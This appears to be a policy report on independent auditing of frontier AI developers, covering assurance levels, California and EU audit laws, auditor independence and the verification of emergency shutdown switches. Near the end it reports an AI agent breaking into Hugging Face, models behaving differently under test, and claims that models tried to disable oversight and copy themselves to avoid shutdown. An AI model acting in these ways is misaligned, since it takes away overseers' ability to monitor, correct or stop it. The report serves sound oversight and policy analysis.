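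The opinion reads: "Halden Labs substantially complied with Section 10 in 2029, except that it released one of six models without testing the final version for biological capabilities." In the report, the auditor explains how this happened and recommends that Halden lock each model before testing it and release only the locked version. The auditor omits the late removals because the act requires a description only of material deviations. The auditor also does not assess the quality of Halden's biology test, because it has no duty to do so.

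### How much an audit takes on trust

Halden's auditor assumed the test logs were genuine. If Halden had forged them, comparing dates would not have revealed the forgery. To make such limits visible, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The level indicates how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions, so an audit could have a high level even if it finds that a company's safeguards are poor.

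| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the conclusion still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, which the auditor queries with safety filters on and off; some internal information; key staff | Most of what the company says about itself |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Part of the models' inner workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
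| 3, high | Several years | All models in full; training data; any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and nobody has tampered with the hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; sites open to inspection at short notice; full access for several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks or found a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

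A level 1 auditor might conclude that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding reveals little about the rest of the company and can quickly go out of date. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, compares written policies with what staff say they do, and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers use. These checks are enough to catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results. A level 2 audit would have caught Halden's untested release, but might well miss a secret training run.

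A level 3 audit is meant to catch most deliberate concealment. At level 4, the auditor assumes that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow level 4 from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. The Illinois threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million audit would cost a covered company at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. The staff time an audit takes and the secrets it exposes may matter more to the company than the fee.

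In January 2026, they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 could be ready by mid-year, with investment in methods and in protecting companies' secrets. They thought levels 3 and 4 needed much more research. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider one of the first level 1 audits to be the review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

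The proposal has more than 40 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Many are from organisations that already assess AI systems or might be paid to do so, which is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend. This does not weaken the point that audits of different depth should carry different labels.

Illinois doesn't require any particular level. An auditor who spent three weeks reading documents and one who spent six months rerunning tests could both report that a developer had "substantially complied". The report must describe the auditor's method, so the difference should be visible there unless the developer redacts the description. Readers who see only the high-level summary may not learn of the difference.

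### Why auditors examine companies as well as models

Most outside assessment of AI has focused on models. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the danger its developer poses, and they describe four ways this happens.

The auditor may examine the wrong model. A developer keeps many versions, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable report on the flagship model does not cover these, but readers may take it as an assessment of the whole company.

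A chatbot can also become more dangerous without any change to its model, for example if the company gives it access to a web browser or relaxes a filter. An audit of the earlier settings would then be out of date.

Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but help with the same project when software splits it into many small steps. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe to use.

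Finally, a company that guards its public service well may still have poor security in its laboratory. A thief who copies the model weights can run the model without any of the filters that the auditor tested.

To catch such problems, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the way the company makes decisions. Records of computing use are especially valuable because training a large model takes a great deal of computing. If a developer cannot account for a tenth of its computing, an auditor would worry that it has an undisclosed training run or doesn't know what its own staff are doing. Interviews can also help, for example by revealing that staff routinely skip a review when a release date is near.

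The Illinois audit examines the company more than the model. It covers internal controls, the powers of senior staff and the risks of internal use, but the clause does not require the auditor to test a model. A strong audit would need both company records and model tests, because the tests show whether the company had good grounds for the decisions in its records.

### What Europe's platform audits have produced

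The closest precedent for yearly compulsory audits of technology companies is the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission designated the first 19 of these services in April 2023, and their owners published the first audit reports in late 2024.

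The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty in the law: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Under the Commission's rules on audit method, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A company with many duties is therefore unlikely to avoid a negative opinion. If it had 50 duties and a 98% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would have a 36% chance of meeting them all. Several services in the first round received a negative overall opinion although they had met most of their duties. The Illinois test of substantial compliance is less strict, but it leaves the auditor to decide how many failures to allow.

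Under the European law, a company that receives an audit opinion other than "positive" has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. It may remove confidential information from the public version of the audit, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full version.

The first round also exposed disputes over method that AI auditors are likely to meet again. Some duties are loosely defined. For instance, platforms must handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, but the law sets no limit in days. The company supplies the benchmark, and the auditor tests against it and may comment on it. A platform that defines "timely" as 30 days can therefore pass with a delay that would fail a platform with a limit of seven. AI developers that set their own danger thresholds have the same freedom, and the stakes are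 higher.

Another dispute concerned duties that the Commission was already investigating. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on these, which the law allows if they explain why. Auditors have an understandable reason not to prejudge a regulator's case, but declining leaves readers without an independent view on the duties where the regulator suspected a breach. An Illinois auditor whose client the Attorney General was suing would be in a similar position, and the act does not specify whether the auditor could leave out the disputed matter.

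### The objection that audits reward paperwork

Sceptics of auditing argue that it rewards good record-keeping more than safety. An auditor can easily count signatures and compare dates, so a company may put its effort into paperwork. A careful laboratory with untidy files could then look worse than a careless one with a large compliance department. Companies also learn to promise only what they can document. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise".

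Paperwork often reveals real failures. Halden's untested model was discovered only because two records disagreed, and a company that keeps no record of what it tested is unlikely to know whether its product is safe. But auditors also need to do more than read paperwork. Brundage and colleagues want them to choose their own measures, repeat the company's tests and interview staff. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

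The reply is convincing for an audit at level 2 or above, where the auditor checks the records against the models and what staff say, but much weaker for the audit that Illinois requires. An auditor there may rerun tests and question engineers if the developer agrees, but can also satisfy the clause just by reading documents. The developer negotiates the contract that determines how much testing and questioning the auditor does.

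## Who audits: licensing, independence and payment

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor that wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody at the company asks for leniency, because both sides know the company can hire someone else.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, sees the same flaw in how bonds were rated before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted, she told Jefferson Public Radio. She wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool that funds the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

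Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on the developer for access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, and can't do its work if the developer withdraws that access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind one of California's new auditor laws, has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

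Auditors' dependence on developers for payment and for access needs different remedies. Paying auditors from a common fund would remove their financial incentive to please the client, but a developer could still deny them access. A legal right of access, such as the Illinois auditor's right to necessary materials, protects an auditor during the audit but doesn't stop the developer from hiring someone else for the next one.

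Some supporters of private auditing expect reputation to keep auditors honest. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, says a single case of fraud can destroy an audit firm, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. But Arthur Andersen approved the books despite the risk to its reputation. Enron's bankruptcy also exposed the faulty audits, whereas a poor AI audit could go unnoticed for years if no accident followed.

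### California's two laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that made California the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. AB 1405 creates a mandatory register of auditors, and SB 813 creates an optional higher tier. Neither law requires developers to undergo audits, and SB 813 says so explicitly.

From January 2029, the first law requires anyone offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" to be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency (text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). A later executive order brought forward the opening of the register. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which seems to mean California law, since auditors must list the California laws under which they work. An organisation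 that only tests models for dangerous abilities, or only performs the Illinois audit, might not have to register.

Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence and records:

- They may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a relationship.
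- They may not evaluate systems or controls that they helped to design or run.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Their staff may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.
- They must keep their reports and the supporting evidence for at least ten years.

Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text lets an auditor apply for a job there days after signing the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, since the hope of a well-paid job can influence an auditor as much as the hope of another contract.

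The audit report must cover matters such as scope, results and possible remedies. It must also describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access available. This gives some protection against the second kind of dependence, because the auditor must by law record any system the company kept them from examining. But the auditor delivers the report to the company, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it.

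Registration proves little about an auditor's quality. The applicant supplies business details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and an operating procedure that names the standards it applies. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. It can investigate reports of misconduct, remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. The act treats licensed accountants who comply with their profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and report contents, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

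SB 813 is more selective. It directs the same agency to develop criteria for recognising independent verification organizations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must demonstrate competence and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It can withdraw recognition for reasons including false statements, conflicts of interest, inadequate records and cybersecurity lapses. Recognised organizations must report each year on their methods and relevant changes in their funding.

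A verification organization may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but not on terms that tie the payment to the result. This prevents the company from paying a bonus for a favourable report, but not from hiring a different organization after an unfavourable one.

A voluntary audit may help a developer in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit performed under a standard identified by the act "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The summary on Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A company could cite the audit as evidence of reasonable care, though the injured person could also cite it if it had identified a weakness that the company then ignored.

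### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked on it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat had required yearly outside audits of factories with high pollution potential since the 1990s. Auditors needed the regulator's accreditation, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor measured the factory's air and water pollution and reported the readings to the regulator, which could order the factory to close.

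The researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old system. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit.
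3. Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The researchers also back-checked factories under the old system to compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the solid particles in their smoke, but the back-checks indicated that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

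Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors alone can't explain the improvement.

The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

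The experiment tested the four changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It does show that accreditation alone had failed, since the auditors who reported false readings were already accredited. California's laws have stricter conflict-of-interest rules than accreditation alone would impose, but they still let clients choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement the experiment removed.

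### A market with few auditors and few clients

Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat design to copy. Each developer could pay a fee into a fund under a fixed formula, and the fund could pay the auditor regardless of what the auditor found. The case for central payment is stronger in AI than in Gujarat because there are so few clients. An auditor with four clients of equal size loses a quarter of its income if one leaves, compared with 0.5% for an auditor with 200 such clients.

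Random assignment is harder to copy. With hundreds of factories, an auditor had little reason to court any particular one. If only three organisations can audit a leading AI laboratory, each has a one in three chance of being assigned to it in any year, and so has a reason to court it. A random draw might also pick an auditor that lacks the right expertise or has a conflict of interest. An official would probably have to draw from a shortlist of suitable auditors, and could rotate them so that none becomes too close to the laboratory.

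The value of back-checks depends on what the auditor is judging. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent AI auditors might disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, with no instrument to settle the matter. A second team could still repeat a sample of model tests, compare the dates in test logs and release records, or check whether an auditor actually interviewed the people named in its report. Paying auditors for accuracy makes sense only for findings that can be checked in these ways. If the fund also rewarded agreement on matters of judgement, auditors would have a reason to guess what the second team would say.

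The fall in emissions may also be hard to reproduce. Truthful audits gave Gujarat's factories a reason to cut pollution because the regulator could act on the readings. A truthful audit of an AI developer will have less effect if the regulator sees only a redacted copy of the report or rarely punishes anyone.

### The November 2026 proposals

California may move closer to the Gujarat design. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. It is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays coverage by the Anadolu news agency. The governor released the report two days later.

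California would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests and assess developers continuously. According to UA.News, they would have sufficient access to the models and, unlike auditors in Illinois, would give regulators their unredacted findings.

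According to CalMatters, the report recommends that the state license these organizations and revoke the licence of any that lacks enough independence or technical expertise. A revocable licence would give an auditor a reason to resist pressure from its client, provided the agency would discover a lenient audit. Under SB 813, by contrast, an auditor that loses its recognition can still work as a registered auditor.

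The experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer hire their own. This would address the choice of auditor more directly than any disclosure rule. But some of the financial conflict would remain if the company could still bargain over the fee or delay payment, so assignment would work best with a fixed fee.

A third recommendation is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud meant to widen access to computing, and not to auditing. A 10% surcharge on ten $1 million audits a year, for example, would raise only $1 million, and it would increase the price difference between a thorough audit and a cheap one. The same money could instead pay for back-checks.

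None of these proposals binds anyone yet. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, and he supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign.

### Auditors inside the laboratory

Auditors could also get better access by working in the developer's offices. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). In an executive order the same month, Newsom asked state officials whether California should require on-site auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom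 Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

An embedded auditor can watch staff make decisions and ask an engineer about a strange test result the same day. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters more than access to documents. He told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving none.

Chiodo nevertheless dislikes embedding auditors in companies. Auditors who work and socialise with the staff come to see them as friends, he argues, and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This problem is separate from payment, so a central fund would not solve it.

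Rotation could keep auditors from growing too close to the company they audit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants and moves them to another site after at most seven years. AI auditors would need much shorter postings, because an AI lab changes far more in seven years than a reactor does. The drawback of short postings is that each new auditor has to learn the company's systems and find out whom to ask.

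The right to publish is also disputed. Anthropic would keep the power to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, although Amodei says it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such power defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Having an outside official review disputed redactions would partly address these objections without exposing real secrets.

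More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September proposing that companies admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's safety staff and full editorial control over its own report, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A company would find it harder to punish one critical group if others could confirm its findings.

Embedded auditors still face the difficulties of testing the model itself. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that models behaved slightly differently depending on whom they appeared to be talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when users presented themselves as employees of an AI laboratory. An auditor working through a company account might therefore see better behaviour than a customer would, although the average effect was small.

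### The shortage of auditors and the case for government evaluators

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of people qualified to audit a frontier developer. If ten developers each needed a yearly audit that occupied 12 specialists for six months, the audits would require roughly the equivalent of 60 full-time specialists. That is a small number for an industry of this size, but most people with the right skills work for the developers or could earn more there.

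The specialists must also cover many fields. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise that matches the development team role by role, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller auditors form consortia or subcontract the parts they cannot do. This gives each audit a wider range of skills but does not increase the total number of specialists.

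Demand for auditors is rising faster than governments are setting rules on who is qualified. The White House's 31 December deadline for hiring external auditors falls months before California has to publish its criteria for verification organizations. Developers hurrying to meet the deadline will have to choose among auditors that no public body has examined.

Governments could employ the evaluators themselves. A public evaluator doesn't depend on the company for fees or repeat business, and the right law would let it demand access rather than ask for it. It can also use classified knowledge, which matters for tests on nuclear or biological weapons, where a private auditor may not know which answers are dangerous. The United Kingdom has shown that a state can recruit for this work. Its AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff.

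The main practical difficulty is capacity, because governments usually pay less than AI companies. Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on the state's expertise and speed. Public evaluators can also depend on companies' goodwill. The American pre-release testing agreements are voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could withdraw. A government evaluator may also come under political pressure, for instance to favour a national champion or to make trouble for a company that has quarrelled with the administration.

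In a mixed system, private auditors could do the long work of reviewing records and controls. The scarce government specialists would work where they add most, testing the most dangerous capabilities and repeating a sample of the private auditors' checks. The people who repeated the measurements in the Gujarat experiment also did not depend on the factories for work.

### Objections to licensing

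Business groups object that the state is licensing a profession that has no agreed methods yet. At a hearing in July 2025, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust, according to a summary by Citizen Portal. The warning has some merit, since the final act tells auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

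Supporters can reply that a state can set rules on honesty before it sets rules on method. It can forbid auditors to check their own work, and require them to disclose what they did not examine, before anyone agrees on the best test for a biological weapon. This reply justifies the register better than a licence, because a licence implies that the state can tell a competent auditor from an incompetent one.

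Registration fees could keep small auditors out. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running the 2025 version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted law caps fees at the reasonable cost of administration but does not require them to cover all of it. If they did, and 50 auditors split a cost of $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but a small nonprofit might not be able to. The state could avoid this by scaling fees to auditors' revenue or by paying part of the cost from taxes.

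Licensing can entrench established firms through high fees and through those firms' influence over the criteria. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know which tests are practical, but they have an interest in criteria that suit their employers and the auditors their employers already use. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation with specialist endorsements, which would let a small group qualify for, say, cybersecurity without showing that it can audit a whole company. SB 813 neither requires nor forbids such tiers.

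The remaining objection is that official standards will fall behind the technology. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier design in which a new commission would have written detailed safety standards and reviewed them at least once a year. The enacted law drops the commission, requires the agency to set criteria for verification organizations, and lets each applicant propose its own benchmarks and methods. A verification organization can therefore replace an obsolete test without waiting for a new regulation. But two organizations may apply tests of very different difficulty, and as long as developers choose their own auditors, they can choose the one with the easier tests.

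## Verifying a claimed safety capability: the case of emergency shutdown

An auditor can confirm that a developer published its safety framework on time by finding the document and checking its date. A safety capability, such as the ability to shut a model down in an emergency, is harder to confirm because a developer may go years without using it. Meanwhile, engineers rewrite the software, staff leave, and customers connect the model to new services. Any of these changes can break the shutdown procedure even though its written description stays the same, so someone has to test it repeatedly to confirm that it still works.

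### Grades of evidence

A developer could support its claim in five ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | The company has decided how to stop the model and who should do it | Nobody may ever have tried it |
| Records of earlier tests or shutdowns | The procedure worked on certain dates | The company chose what to test and record, and the system may have changed since |
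| Announced demonstration | The procedure works in front of an outside witness | The company could put its best engineers on duty and repair faults the night before |
| Unannounced drill | Staff and equipment can do it on an ordinary day | Other days, sites or kinds of failure may be different |
| Continuous monitoring | The shutdown equipment still works between drills | The company may run copies that the monitoring does not cover |

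Under continuous monitoring, each server running the model might confirm to the verifier every few minutes that it still accepts a stop command. This would catch a technical fault long before the next drill. A good scheme would still include drills, because only a drill shows whether the engineer on duty at 3 a.m. knows whom to call and is willing to cut off paying customers.

The value of evidence also depends on the scale of the shutdown it records. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the June 2026 export controls on Mythos and Fable forced Anthropic to remove public access to both models. A record of that withdrawal is better evidence that Anthropic can cut off public access than a drill on 1% of its servers. But it does not show whether Anthropic could also have stopped the copies it was using internally.

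### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a 13 July draft that Lieu's office posted, covers an AI system if it took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Illinois counts all of a developer's revenue, so a company that earned $2 billion, but only $300 million from its AI system, could be a large developer there and fall outside the federal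 bill. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end all users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
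- shut the system down.

When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider milder measures, such as slowing the model or disabling one of its abilities. The department's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are not due until 180 days after enactment, so companies could have to comply with the rules for three months before they see the standards.

A company would have 15 days after learning of a "covered incident" to report it. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. They also include a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. After determining that an incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director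 of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied.

The department must then verify compliance through an audit, remote data, an inspection or another forensic review. The bill requires no drill or demonstration before an emergency, although the department could investigate a company earlier and might add tests in its rules. The bill excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A company that never tested its switch might first discover a defect when it received an order, and it would then seem to have 30 days to fix it before the daily fines could apply.

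The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, although Lieu's office presents it as a response to that incident. The bill excludes events during red teaming or other structured testing, and OpenAI said the break-in occurred during an internal evaluation. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, but Broadband Breakfast notes that OpenAI used a model it had not released.

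The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants it passed before this Congress ends. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas gaining bipartisan support, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

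### California's proposals

An earlier California bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). Jackson (2025) observed in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that the expert report Newsom commissioned after the veto did not mention a kill switch.

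Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, when the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* directed the Government Operations Agency to advise on whether requiring a kill switch for frontier models would be feasible and likely to be effective. An independent verification organization would check "on an ongoing basis" that the switch worked. This continuing check is the main element missing from the federal bill.

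According to CalMatters, the agency's November report recommends that developers of large AI systems show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes this as a duty to develop "verified risk-containment protocols". Developers would prepare these protocols with their cloud providers, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The protocols would cover stopping training runs, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would test them regularly, in part to confirm that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

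The developer would have the first responsibility for containing a problem. California could order an immediate halt if the company failed or refused to act and there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. UA.News reports that the order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance. The federal bill has no equivalent power for threats that have not yet produced a covered incident.

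The Californian recommendations come closer than H.R. 9917 to the upper grades of evidence, but they are not law. Much also depends on what "regularly" means in practice and whether developers would know the test dates in advance.

### What a shutdown rule would have to specify

A verifier can judge whether a shutdown succeeded only if the rule defines success. To define it, a regulator would have to settle at least four matters.

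The rule must specify which copies and customers it covers. A developer may run the same model in its public chatbot, in several cloud companies' data centres, in versions adapted for particular clients and in its own research. Some copies may be operating as agents that have started programs on other people's computers, and those programs can keep running after the model stops. The developer would need an up-to-date inventory of its copies, and the verifier would need a way to check it for omissions, for example by comparing it with records of computing use.

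A shutdown requirement must also set a time limit and state when the clock starts and stops. H.R. 9917 requires a company to preserve evidence, notify users and confirm an order "as soon as practicable", which sets no fixed deadline for judging a drill. A regulator could instead require a company to refuse new requests within five minutes of receiving an order, stop all agents within 15 minutes and account for every copy within two hours. These figures are illustrative, but staff could practise meeting such limits and a verifier could measure whether they did.

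Who can order a shutdown matters inside the company as well as in government. A shutdown may come too late if it needs the chief executive's approval, or happen by mistake if any engineer can start it. The company also needs a way to tell genuine government orders from forged ones, since a criminal or a hostile state could do great damage by triggering a shutdown.

Finally, the regulator must protect services that depend on the model. A hospital or power company may rely on it for daily work, and a sudden halt could itself endanger people. H.R. 9917 directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The backup needs its own drills. If it shares a fault with the model it replaces, switching to it will not remove the danger.

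A developer cannot recall model weights it has already released, even if a rule requires it. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own machines, and the developer can stop only the copies it controls. The same is true of stolen weights. According to Al Bayan, the Californian report acknowledges how hard it is to disable models on independent servers. A shutdown certificate for an openly released model would therefore cover only the developer's own service, and the developer can reliably contain such a model only before releasing it.

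### How many drills are enough

Suppose a shutdown procedure fails on a fraction *p* of occasions. If drills are independent, the chance that *n* drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When all *n* succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, because a higher failure rate would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time.

Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For more than a few drills, *p* is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

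| Drills, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 (monthly for a year) | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 52 (weekly for a year) | 5.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Thirty shutdown drills without a failure support a claim that the switch fails less than 10% of the time, and 300 support a claim of less than 1%. A single successful demonstration proves that a shutdown is possible, but it is almost no evidence that the switch is reliable.

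Failures raise the bound quickly. One failure in 30 drills puts it at about 15%, and a company would need 46 drills with only one failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 10%. The company therefore has a reason to declare a failed drill invalid, or to stop testing as soon as the figures look good. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no one requires them to disclose these choices as decisions. For shutdown drills, the regulator could fix the number of drills in advance, define failure and require the company to report every attempt. If engineers redesign the switch after a failure, the count should start again, because the earlier drills tested a different system.

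The formula also assumes that the drills are independent, and drills can easily violate this assumption. Thirty drills in one afternoon would use the same staff, software version and network, so none of them would detect a fault that appears only during a weekend software update. If a company held three drills a week for ten weeks, and each week's drills always succeeded or failed together, it would have only ten independent results, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 9.5%.

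Drills may also fail to represent emergencies. Companies prefer to run them at quiet times and on a small part of the service to avoid disrupting customers. A real emergency might come during a cyberattack that has also disabled the staff's messaging system. If such attacks made up one emergency in 100, a switch that failed in all of them but worked in every other emergency would have an overall failure rate of only 1%. A verifier can reduce this problem by choosing times and sites at random and testing the hardest conditions separately.

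Time also limits what drills can prove. At one a week, 300 drills take almost six years, and by then few of the original models or servers are likely to remain in use. Developers can run small automated tests more often. But stopping one server 300 times does not show that a developer can stop 100,000 at once, so it would still need occasional full-scale drills.

### Models that behave differently under test

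A model may also behave differently when it appears to be under test, as in the small effect that the Transluce researchers found. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) includes a much stronger claim from Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. He says advanced models in controlled tests tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down. Chaudhry was supporting the bill and named no study, so his statement is weak evidence of how often this happens.

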